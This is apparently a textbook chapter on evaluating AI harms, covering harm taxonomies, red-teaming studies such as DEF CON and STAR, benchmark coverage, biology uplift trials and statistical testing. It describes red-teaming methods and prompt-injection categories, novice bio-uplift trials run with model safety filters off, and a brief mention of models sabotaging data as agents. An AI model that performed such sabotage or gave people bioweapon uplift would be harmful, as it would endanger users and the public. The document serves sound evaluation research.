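A harm rarely affects everyone equally, so reviewers want to know who suffers it and under what conditions. Suppose the health assistant's reviewers can run 1,200 test conversations. Their list has four harms (wrong doses, missed emergencies, privacy leaks and false reassurance), and they want to compare five groups of users and six languages. The table shows how many conversations each category gets as they divide the 1,200 more finely.

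| How they divide the work | Cells | Conversations per cell | Chance of seeing no failure in a cell where the true failure rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By harm | 4 | 300 | Under 0.001% |
| By harm and user group | 20 | 60 | 5% |
| By harm, user group and language | 120 | 10 | 60% |
| The same, with short and long conversations kept apart | 240 | 5 | 77% |

The last column is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of conversations in the cell, assuming the conversations are independent. With 120 cells, an assistant that failed 5 per cent of the time everywhere would still show no failures in about 72 of them. A reader of the finished grid could easily conclude that the assistant failed only in the areas covered by the other 48.

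Pooling the conversations across harms and groups gives 200 for each language, which is enough for a rough comparison of languages. But pooling can hide a fault that depends on a combination of these factors. If the assistant fails only older people who write in Vietnamese, the evidence is in just 40 of the 1,200 conversations. If its only fault is getting those people's doses wrong, the evidence is in just ten conversations.

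### Spreading testers across a list

The public exercise at DEF CON in August 2023 was an early large attempt to test models against a taxonomy of harms. Over three days, participants attacked eight models from leading AI companies in a contest with 21 categories. Some concerned security, such as getting a model to reveal a credit card number. Others covered false information about politics, law, economics or geography, as well as demographic stereotypes, contradictions, maths errors and claims of AI sentience. One category, "unknown prompt injection", covered new ways of slipping instructions to a model. Testing every model in every category would mean covering 168 combinations, and more if the results were also divided by language or user group.

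In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to control more closely where testers spent their effort. A program randomly filled in a template to produce instructions for each conversation. These gave the tester a rule to try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and a kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target, defined by race, gender or both. The tester chose the topic.

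In January 2024, 225 testers spent 1,614 hours holding 8,360 conversations with a chatbot under this scheme, or about 12 minutes per conversation. Scoring the conversations took another 1,622 hours, so a review that budgets only for testing may run out of money halfway through.

Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference to how often the chatbot produced hate or stereotypes, but a statistical model that included combinations of the two fitted the results better. The chatbot was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. A review with separate rows for race and gender could have missed this. Weidinger and colleagues warn that getting a reliable figure for every combination requires a sample that grows with the number of combinations, so they kept that number small.

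The researchers wanted people from each targeted group to judge the conversations about that group, but could not recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as planned. Some cells therefore had little data. Members of the targeted group found hate speech in 50 per cent of the relevant conversations and outsiders in 41 per cent, so the figure in a cell depends partly on who judges the conversations.

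Weidinger and colleagues also compared samples of their STAR conversations with samples from DEF CON and an earlier Anthropic exercise. They sorted these, along with real conversations that users had flagged as bad, into 20 clusters of similar content. The STAR conversations were mostly about the subjects in the instructions, such as gender stereotypes, racism and medicine. Testers in the other two exercises had more freedom, but their conversations also concentrated on a few subjects, including malicious requests in the Anthropic exercise and passwords and personal data at DEF CON.

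"STAR: SocioTechnical Approach to Red Teaming Language Models" concludes that open-ended instructions do not produce broader coverage, but the counts support only the weaker claim that detailed instructions let organisers choose the subjects. The three largest clusters hold 56 per cent of the STAR sample and 43 per cent of the DEF CON sample, so the STAR conversations were if anything more concentrated. The exercises also used different models and had different aims, so their spread can only be compared roughly.

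The wording of a category may matter, as well as whether it is on the list. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had an AI model attack a copy of itself and four other models, making 22,500 attempts under 45 versions of the instructions. The attacks succeeded 18.3 per cent of the time when the instructions named only a broad domain of harm, 16.1 per cent when they also named a subdomain, and 17.3 per cent when they added one particular harm.

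These averages combine opposite patterns. For physical harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions succeeded most often. Finer categories therefore do not always lead testers to more failures. Instructions that defined the harm also had a lower success rate than those that did not, but only particular templates included definitions, and other features of those templates may explain the difference. Human testers may also respond differently. Feffer and colleagues reasonably conclude that a low count in one category reflects the instructions as well as the model.

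### Testing the list itself

People who use a taxonomy are well placed to notice when two headings overlap or a failure fits under none of them. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise whose organisers asked people using a taxonomy to report these problems. The organisers were Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs public tests of AI, and a US government partner that the paper does not name.

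The exercise grew out of an online contest that 457 people joined in the autumn of 2024. Contestants had to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser get facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. The testers worked in two teams to attack office software from four owners, using six categories of risk from NIST's generative AI profile, a US government guide to the risks of such systems. They also had to judge how useful the profile was as a framework for red teaming.

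This is a sensible way to test a list, but Kennedy and colleagues' paper describes the design without giving results, so it offers no evidence of how good the profile is. The choice of testers may also have affected what they noticed. People who score well in a contest can produce the failures its organisers asked for, but noticing failures the organisers overlooked is a different skill.

Kennedy and colleagues cite a criticism that popular lists are too general to use without adapting them to local norms. A third exercise, which Humane Intelligence ran with Singapore's media and technology regulator, addressed this problem by concentrating on bias and examining it across nine countries and languages in the Asia-Pacific region. In terms of the health assistant's grid, the organisers covered fewer rows of harms so that they could cover more languages.

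### A benchmark for every category

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark has two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and a confidential one for official grades. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard category. Suppliers divided the prompts evenly between two imagined users: a naive one who asks for something harmful directly, and a knowledgeable one who tries a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. An official test therefore has about 500 prompts for each of the 24 combinations of hazard category and user type.

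Cells of this size give much steadier figures than the ten conversations in the health assistant's grid. MLCommons could fill cells this large because it limited version 1.0 to English and to single questions and replies, and used no expert attackers. It planned to add French, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. Keeping 500 prompts in every cell for all four languages would take 48,000 official prompts.

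AILuminate also combines two scopes. Its 12 categories make it a structured review, and each category is a specific test with a fixed procedure and a grade from Poor to Excellent. A developer can see how the chatbot did on privacy or self-harm as well as its overall grade.

### Reviewing rights without a score

Some harms have no obvious unit to count. A fundamental rights impact assessment, which the EU AI Act requires for certain high-risk AI systems, describes them in words. According to Bogen, assessors compare the harms a system is likely to cause with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Human rights impact assessments make a similar comparison with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

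Suppose a public clinic wants to use the health assistant to decide which patients a nurse calls back first. The assessors would take the rights one at a time and ask who might lose something, how badly, and what the clinic could do about it. Under non-discrimination, they might find that patients who describe their pain briefly, or through a relative, drop down the queue. Under privacy, they might find that parents can read what their teenage children have written. They would probably learn more about these problems from interviews and the clinic's current records than from test prompts.

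The review produces a written argument about each right, usually with no pass mark. This format suits questions about queues, staff and family accounts, which depend on the clinic as much as on the model. It also makes poor work harder to detect, because "We considered the right to privacy" could describe a month of interviews or an afternoon at a desk. Bogen warns that investigating a long list properly takes a great deal of money and expertise, and that some disputes about impacts are too deep to settle by adding them to a list.

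### Measuring coverage

Coverage depends on what evaluators count in the denominator. If the health assistant's reviewers test every harm and user group in three of the six languages, they have covered all of the harms and half of the cells. If most users write in those three languages, they may have covered 90 per cent of actual use. All three figures are correct, but the reviewers still haven't tested the assistant for people who write in the other three languages.

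*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured benchmark coverage against the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act. The Code lists 13 capabilities, or things a model can do, and nine propensities, or things it tends to do. The study used an AI model to decide which of these 22 categories each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tested. To check the AI model's labels, human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

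| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (to present false information as fact) | About 105,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Processing several kinds of data, such as text and images | 9,502 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
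| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 |

The zeros apply to these six benchmarks, not to the whole field. Most are general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and one, MMLU, supplies 59 per cent of the questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which might have counted towards automated AI research, and SecureBio, a test they had found in use at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that developers commission more specialised tests, often in confidence. Their result is good evidence that publishing scores on popular benchmarks doesn't show that a company has assessed the Code's risks, but it provides little information about what companies test in private.

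Yu and colleagues counted benchmarks instead of questions, and included only safety benchmarks. Of the 210 they reviewed, 170 test known risks with preset triggers, such as a fixed set of prompts that have defeated safeguards before. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers already understand. Five cover documented problems that safety tests usually neglect, such as models doing worse on data unlike their training data. Only two look for unforeseen risks. One of these has several models interact, which can lead to herd behaviour.

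Yu and colleagues see a serious imbalance in these figures, but part of it follows from what a benchmark is. A fixed set of items with a fixed scoring rule suits known risks, and people looking for unknown ones tend to use other methods, which a survey of benchmarks doesn't cover. The figures are more worrying for an organisation that relies on benchmarks alone, because even if it ran all 210, it would be looking almost entirely for problems that somebody had already described.

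### Does a completed list mean a complete review?

A review can fill in every entry in its taxonomy and still miss harms, if only because reputable taxonomies differ. The table compares the headings from DEF CON with those of AILuminate.

| Harm | DEF CON, 2023 | AILuminate, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | No category | Part of specialised advice |
| Suicide and self-harm | No category | Own category |
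| Different answers in different languages | Own category | No category |
| Demographic stereotypes | Own category | No category, though hate covers demeaning replies |
| Political misinformation | Own category | No category, though specialised advice covers elections |

A company could complete either list for the health assistant and miss something that the other would have caught. Even completing both would not reveal that the assistant confuses the writer with the patient, so reviews also need some exploratory work.

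Lists can also hide a gap by merging categories. Prandi and colleagues grouped the Code's categories under its four main systemic risks, using their own judgement because the Code does not say which belong where. They counted hallucination and bias as components of harmful manipulation, so 88 per cent of all questions fell under that risk, most of them about hallucination or bias. Only 642 of about 172,000 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive. The merged figure alone would make manipulation look like the best-tested risk of the four.

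Lists of harms become outdated as AI systems change. The AILuminate categories describe harmful content in a chatbot's replies, so they do not fit the sabotage in the previous section's auditing game, where models deleted data or damaged code while working as agents. MLCommons expected to revise its list and named bias, longer conversations and other media among the things to add. Bogen recommends updating lists regularly and giving outsiders a way to report harms that a list is leading people to overlook.

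A more awkward problem is that a category can contain many questions that barely test it. In Prandi and colleagues' study, most of the 9,502 questions on processing several kinds of data contain only text, though their number makes this seem the best-tested capability. The study counted a geometry question that describes a diagram in words, which can't test whether a model understands a picture. Similarly, most of the 813 questions on misalignment with human values tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, and a model could answer all of these correctly while ignoring what its users want.

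AILuminate has a similar weakness on health. Under its scoring guide for specialised advice, scorers check whether a reply contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, but disregard whether the advice is true. If the health assistant recommended ten times the correct dose and told the patient to consult a doctor, it could pass this category. The rule makes sense for a general chatbot, because scorers without medical training can apply it consistently. But a company that cited the resulting grade as evidence of safe medical advice would mislead its customers.

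The case for lists is still strong. A shared list cuts short arguments over topics and, as Bogen points out, keeps teams from duplicating one another's analysis. Weidinger and colleagues add that testers left to themselves tend to look for weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit, especially when a contest rewards failures that are easy to identify. Some basic harms may then get no attention because everyone assumes that somebody else is covering them.

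But a list of harms helps only if those harms are worth testing for. The DEF CON exercise had a category for bad maths, and 9 per cent of its sampled conversations fell into a cluster about maths, compared with almost none in the other two red-teaming exercises. Of the conversations that real users had flagged, 30 per cent were in a cluster of advice and recommendations, compared with under 2 per cent from each red-teaming exercise. The two sets of conversations needn't match, since users flag replies for many reasons and some bad recommendations are merely annoying. Still, a gap this large should prompt organisers to ask whether their list leaves out ordinary ways that people are harmed.

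The best argument for a list is that it makes some omissions visible. Prandi and colleagues could find five untested categories only because the Code had named them, whereas critics of a free search have no such list to check it against. Reviewers can still hide an omission if they fill an empty category with whatever loosely related questions they have, as happened with images.

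## Focused evaluation of a single harm

An entry on a list of harms, such as "missed emergencies", names only an outcome. To explain how that outcome comes about, investigators in a focused evaluation state who suffers the harm and what happens to them, trace the steps from the system's output to the injury, and choose how to study each step. Bogen says that combining figures with descriptions in this way can help persuade organisations to act.

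### From output to injury

For the health assistant, the harm might be that someone having a stroke gets treatment too late because of the assistant's advice. The table divides this into four steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | Ways to study it |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes the problem | The user leaves out the symptom that matters | Reading real conversations, with permission |
| The assistant replies | It does not advise urgent care | Written test cases; probing by emergency doctors |
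| The user decides what to do | The user stays at home, whatever the advice | A trial with ordinary users |
| Treatment begins | It begins too late to prevent injury | Interviews with emergency staff; hospital records |

No single method covers every step. Doctors who probe the assistant may find strange failures without learning how common they are. Hospital records list injuries but seldom include what the assistant told the patient.

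Investigators can combine the results by following a group of people through the steps. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people with a real emergency consult the assistant, and 600 of them leave out something important. The assistant fails to advise urgent care for 5 per cent of the 400 who describe their symptoms fully and 30 per cent of the other 600, which is 20 people and 180 people. A trial suggests that half of these 200 would go to hospital anyway, while a tenth of the 800 who got the right advice would stay at home. That means 180 people delay treatment, 100 after the wrong advice and 80 after the right advice.

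The calculation helps the company decide what to fix. Making the assistant perfect on full descriptions would prevent only eight of the 180 delays. If the assistant asked follow-up questions and did as well for the other 600 people as it does for the first 400, it would prevent 60.

Sometimes the methods disagree. The assistant's score on written cases might improve while emergency staff report more patients arriving late. Investigators can't sensibly average a test score and an interview, so they have to ask whether both concern the same step, the same kind of patient and the same version of the assistant. Perhaps the new version recognises more strokes but writes such long replies that frightened people stop reading.

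The 180 delays should also be compared with the number that would occur without the assistant. If 250 of the same people would have delayed treatment without it, the assistant prevents more delays than it causes, even though it falsely reassures some people who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. Researchers mostly use the term when studying whether a model makes people more capable of causing harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) criticizes red teams for usually stopping once a model has produced harmful text, and for rarely asking whether anyone could use the text or how far the same person would have got with a search engine.

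They recommend comparing three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI system working alone, and people working with the system. Two ratios then summarise the results:

uplift = people with AI ÷ people without AI

synergy = people with AI ÷ whichever is better, people alone or AI alone

If novices complete 10 per cent of tasks by themselves and 30 per cent with a model, the uplift is 3. If the model alone completes 60 per cent, the synergy is 0.5, because novices using it complete only half as many tasks. Without testing the model alone, investigators could not tell whether a disappointing result came from a weak model or from people who used it badly.

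When nobody succeeds without AI, the uplift ratio divides by zero and becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has made a previously impossible task possible. In a small trial, though, one lucky success could set off that warning. The ratio also doesn't show absolute ability, since a rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent gives the same uplift as a rise from 10 to 50 per cent.

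Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make weapons, so they use harmless tasks that seem to need similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues want them to check that performance on such a task predicts performance on other, related tasks. This is a sensible precaution, but nobody can check whether it predicts performance on the dangerous task itself.

### Help for novices in biology

One much-studied worry is that AI models could help an untrained person produce a dangerous virus. Such a person would need correct information, enough understanding to apply it, and the skill to do the laboratory work. They would also have to obtain materials and find a way to cause harm with the virus. Studies have examined the early steps separately and reached quite different results.

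The Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed in 2025, mainly concerns information. Its questions describe practical problems that an expert might have to solve during an experiment. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the parts they took. Novices with AI models scored 28 per cent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 per cent. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), adds that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of experts on questions in their own specialities.

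A high score is good evidence that a model knows things virologists find useful. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the test does not measure the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers also left out 172 of the 279 questions because they included images. Laboratory work often depends on what people see, such as whether cells look healthy, so the written questions don't test part of the skill.

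Righetti was also a senior author of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised controlled trial that tested whether models help novices do the work itself. In such a trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. The team recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them AI models and internet access, and the other 76 internet access only.

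The participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with up to 39 four-hour sessions each. They received goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments. The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

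| Completing the three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The models did not increase the number of people who finished, but there were signs that they helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, and on average they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.

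### Why the test and the trial differ

Experts wrote the virology questions in the language of their field, with the relevant facts already selected. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and then ask the model a question. The novice also may not be able to tell if the answer is wrong.

A second trial supports this explanation, because it also used novices but kept them at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). But models working alone often did better than novices using them. In Vaccaro and colleagues' terms, uplift was high but synergy was often below 1.

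The assisted novices still had low accuracy. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter post, puts it at 17 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for novices without models. These figures don't quite give the ratio of 4.16, presumably because that ratio came from a statistical model, but they show that uplift can be large even when performance is mediocre.

Physical skill probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how to handle a flask without contaminating it, which is hard to explain in text. Over the weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the two trials, suggests that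 uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

How participants used the models may also have limited the benefit. All of them had four hours of training in using AI, but 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. However, people who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells, so telling participants to use the models more might have achieved little.

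Some accounts of the trial put too much blame on poor physical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the conversations and laboratory notebooks to find where people had failed at assembling DNA. Participants had to choose the right materials before starting that work by hand, and they could solve that problem at a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 of the 77 people with access to models as having requested the correct materials. Many of them had also requested wrong materials and later used those instead. By the new count, only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 21 per cent of the 56 but 41 per cent of the 29. Some of the others had followed bad advice from a model.

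The recount makes incorrect advice a more important cause of failure. However, 41 per cent is probably too high an estimate of how many novices could do the manual part, because those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that some of the others might have failed in the laboratory even with the right materials. The reanalysis is a good example of mixed methods because it used the notebooks to distinguish clumsy work from a bad plan, which the success rate alone could not do.

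### What the wide interval allows

The laboratory trial does not rule out that models helped novices, because only nine people completed the core tasks and a few more successes would have changed the result. The completion rate was 5.2 per cent with models and 6.6 per cent without, a ratio of 0.79, which suggests that models slightly hindered novices. Had three more people with models succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.38.

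Hong and colleagues therefore made another estimate after the trial, combining evidence from all five tasks that participants attempted. They estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models making success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. Under the assumptions of the analysis, the probability that models helped was 85.5 per cent. For the three core tasks as a sequence, the same analysis gave a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

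The trial also had limited power, so it could easily miss a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models truly doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size with so few successes would detect the effect only 36 per cent of the time. It would miss even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

The interval's upper limit of 2.62 still offers some reassurance to someone who would change a policy only if models made novices five times as likely to succeed, but not to someone who would worry about a doubling. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend choosing, before the trial, the smallest effect that matters, and making the trial large enough to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it.

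The estimate describes average novices, but a policymaker may be more concerned about an unusually patient and able person with months to spare. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that these models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, and that they handle poorly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could find greater uplift.

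*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests whether a model can plan a complete laboratory procedure for copying and assembling DNA, gives a less optimistic picture of the models' abilities. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6 per cent overall. Of 50 tasks that required a full set of instructions, it failed to solve 14 in ten attempts at each. Its failed plans usually looked complete and well reasoned but contained mistakes that only someone familiar with the work would notice.

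These findings are compatible, because a model may now choose the right materials in the 2025 exercise and still make one serious mistake in a longer plan. If a plan needs ten correct decisions and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 35 per cent of its plans will be free of errors. An expert could correct the rest, but a novice would probably notice the errors only when the experiment failed. Better models may therefore help experts sooner than they help novices, and a trial with only novices cannot test this.

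Linking laboratory success to an outbreak requires another method, because no experiment can cover the whole pathway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. It makes sense for the likelihood to rise less than the uplift if other obstacles remain after someone has learned to do the laboratory work. The estimate is still a judgement about events nobody has observed, from forecasters who had mostly overestimated the trial's result. Their risk estimates became more alike after they saw that result and one another's forecasts, but this does not show that the estimates are accurate.

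### Pretrial risk tools

Social harms often depend more on institutions than on what a user does with an answer. Pretrial risk tools, which predate chatbots, are one example. Some American courts use them to score how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and judges may consult the score when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

A narrow evaluation compares error rates, such as how often a tool gives high scores to people of each race who then cause no problems. Bogen describes how academics and advocates built on such quantitative evaluations to examine other ways the tools contributed to injustice, citing Koepke and Robinson's 2018 analysis of bail reform.

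Tracing the steps shows why error rates were not enough. Arrest records partly reflect where police patrol, so a tool trained on them may rate people as more dangerous because their area is heavily policed. The error rates are also incomplete, because nobody can observe whether a person held in jail would have come to court.

Judges then decide what to do with the scores. Suppose a tool has the same error rates for two groups and gives low scores to 100 people in each. If judges release 90 people from one group and 70 from the other, 20 more people in the second group wait for trial in jail. Comparing the tool's error rates would not reveal this difference, and retraining the tool would not fix it. Investigators need records of the judges' decisions to find it, and they might watch hearings or interview judges and defence lawyers to explain it.

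The people affected can describe consequences that do not appear in court data, such as losing a job after a week in jail. Bogen gives a similar role to Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, an ethnography of what predictive models did to poor communities in the United States. Ethnographers spend time with people and study how they live, which suits harms that build up through many dealings with officials. Ethnography cannot measure the share of cases in which a harm occurs, but investigators can learn from it which records to count.

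### Checking an organisation's practice

The conformity assessment in the EU AI Act is a procedural example of focused evaluation. Before a company puts a high-risk AI system on the EU market, it must establish that the system and the company's procedures meet the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data, technical records and human oversight. Companies carry out the assessment themselves for many systems, but some systems require an outside body.

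Suppose the Act treats the health assistant as high-risk, and an assessor examines the company's risk management. The assessor has to turn a general duty into questions about what people did. Did the company identify missed emergencies as a risk? Did it estimate how often they happen and how serious they are? Who could delay a release because of them, and what happens when a user reports one?

The company's written policy may answer all of these questions well even if staff don't follow it, so the assessor also needs evidence that they do. One way to get this is to trace a known problem through the organisation, such as the interpreter's report that the assistant mistakes the writer for the patient. Perhaps an engineer recorded it the same day, but nobody took responsibility for it for six weeks, and the team then released a fix without testing it in other languages. The policy, the engineer's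 account and the release records would each give only part of this history.

This evidence concerns the company's ability to notice and correct failures, not how often the assistant harms anyone. The quality of a company's records does not establish whether its product is safe. Bogen warns that organisations conducting narrow inquiries may be tempted to reduce the work to a checklist. That temptation is probably strongest here, because documents are easier to check than what staff routinely do. Poor procedures are still a good reason to expect trouble later, when the system or its users change and nobody is responsible for checking again.

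### Omissions, choices and delays

A focused evaluation can examine every step it includes and still leave out an important route to harm. The laboratory trial excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it divided the work into separate tasks, which makes a whole project look easier than it would be. It also barred participants from asking other people for help, which makes the project look harder. Righetti writes in his post for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effects of AI outside the laboratory. He adds that this trial directly addressed only one threat, and that studies of how AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run.

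Bogen recommends that investigators define the question together with outside experts and the people affected, who may know of ways the harm could occur that the organisation has overlooked. For the health assistant, a patients' association might point out that some people use it because they can't afford to see a doctor. Advice to seek urgent care would do these people little good, however often the assistant gave it.

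Investigators also have considerable freedom to choose their methods, and an organisation can use that freedom to get a flattering answer. A developer could cite the laboratory trial to show that its models made no significant difference to novices, while a critic could cite the computer-based trial to show that models made them four times as accurate. Both would be reporting real findings, but about different parts of the same pathway.

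The same problem occurs within a single trial. Among everyone who joined the laboratory trial, those with models did better at growing cells, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. A researcher free to choose which group to report after seeing the results could have announced either finding.

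Hong and colleagues limited this freedom by registering their main measure before the trial began and their full analysis plan before anyone learned which group each participant belonged to. They still had to make changes. For example, after the trial they lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level, because participants had received too little material to reach it. They had not yet seen the groups' results, so they could not have picked a pass mark that favoured one group.

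Strict rules about method also have drawbacks. Bogen points out that investigators who insist on established methods may leave important questions unanswered because no such method exists yet, or may exclude approaches that communities have developed themselves. Registration suits a trial with a clear outcome better than months of interviews, where investigators often base the next question on what they just heard. Investigators doing that kind of work can at least explain how they chose their methods and which ones they tried and dropped.

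Delay is harder to avoid. Four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial, and participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, readers interested in the latest models had to guess how much had changed.

Righetti proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on each new model. A company could then strengthen a model's safeguards if a later trial found a problem. He acknowledges that this would not work if the company cannot reverse a release or if the danger in the months between trials is too great. He also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear.

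Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate how uplift rises with benchmark scores, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. This could save a lot of time, but it requires results from many comparable trials. In biology, a prediction based only on the virology test would have been badly wrong about uplift in the laboratory in 2025.

Evaluators can also compare new models with old ones directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on a single programming task, and it measured only the difference between the two models. To measure how much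 either model helps people, researchers would also need a group working without AI.

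## Specific tests against a defined standard

Some readers find the laboratory trial of novices reassuring and others find it worrying, depending on how large an effect they would tolerate. In a specific test, evaluators should decide before they see the results what to measure, how to score it and which value would change a decision. Bogen traces many of these tests to field experiments on housing discrimination, in which researchers checked whether landlords refused people or offered them worse terms because of a legally protected characteristic.

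### From concept to decision

A specific test links a concern to a decision in six steps. The table shows these steps for the health assistant and for an imaginary tool that screens job applications.

| Step | Health assistant | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Safety in an emergency | Equal treatment of applicants |
| Measurable quantity | Share of emergencies in which it advises urgent care | One group's selection rate divided by another's |
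| Items or data | 500 written cases | A year of applications |
| Scoring rule | A reply counts if it tells the user to get help at once | An applicant counts as selected if invited to an interview |
| Threshold | 95 per cent | 0.8 |
| Decision | Release the assistant or hold it back | Keep the tool or investigate it |

People can reasonably disagree at every step. Suppose the assistant advises getting help at once in 470 of the 500 cases, and seeing a doctor the same day in another 12. The assistant scores 96.4 per cent and passes if the milder advice counts as correct, but scores 94 per cent and fails if it doesn't. The physicians need to decide whether to accept such replies before they score any.

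Bogen warns that familiar thresholds may have no particular meaning in the setting where evaluators apply them, and can create false confidence. If the threshold is 95 per cent, an assistant that only just meets it misses 25 emergencies in 500. That could be better than a telephone advice line or much worse, and nobody can tell which from the threshold alone. She recommends reviewing thresholds regularly with experts and the public, and accepts that the right one may differ between settings.

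The data needed for a test may also be missing. According to Bogen, many proposals for AI accountability assume that suitable methods and benchmarks already exist. An employer that has used a hiring tool for a year may have the necessary records, but testing a chatbot before its release usually requires someone to write the prompts and grade the replies.

Some specific tests involve no numbers. An assessor who checks whether a developer keeps sufficient technical records still needs a requirement, evidence and a rule for judging that evidence. Here "sufficient" serves as the threshold, so the assessor should say in advance which missing records would count as a failure.

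### Testing a hypothesis

Even carefully written cases are only a sample of what users might ask, so a score near the threshold may be partly due to luck. Bogen says that researchers compare specific audits to hypothesis testing in science, a way of judging whether an observed effect is probably real or could easily have arisen by chance.

Evaluators start with a null hypothesis, a claim that they keep until the evidence against it is strong enough. For the health assistant, the null hypothesis could be that its true success rate, over all the cases that physicians might write in this way, is 95 per cent or lower. Suppose the assistant gets 480 of the 500 cases right, which is 96 per cent. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 95 per cent would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time, and this probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers often reject the null hypothesis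 only when the p-value is below 0.05, or 5 per cent, so the assistant would need at least 484 right answers.

The evaluators can make the error of clearing an assistant that is not good enough, or of failing to clear one that is. The 5 per cent rule limits how often they make the first error. The test's power is their chance of avoiding the second. If the assistant's true rate is 98 per cent, this test will clear it about 97 per cent of the time, but only about two thirds of the time if the true rate is 97 per cent. Writing more cases would increase the power.

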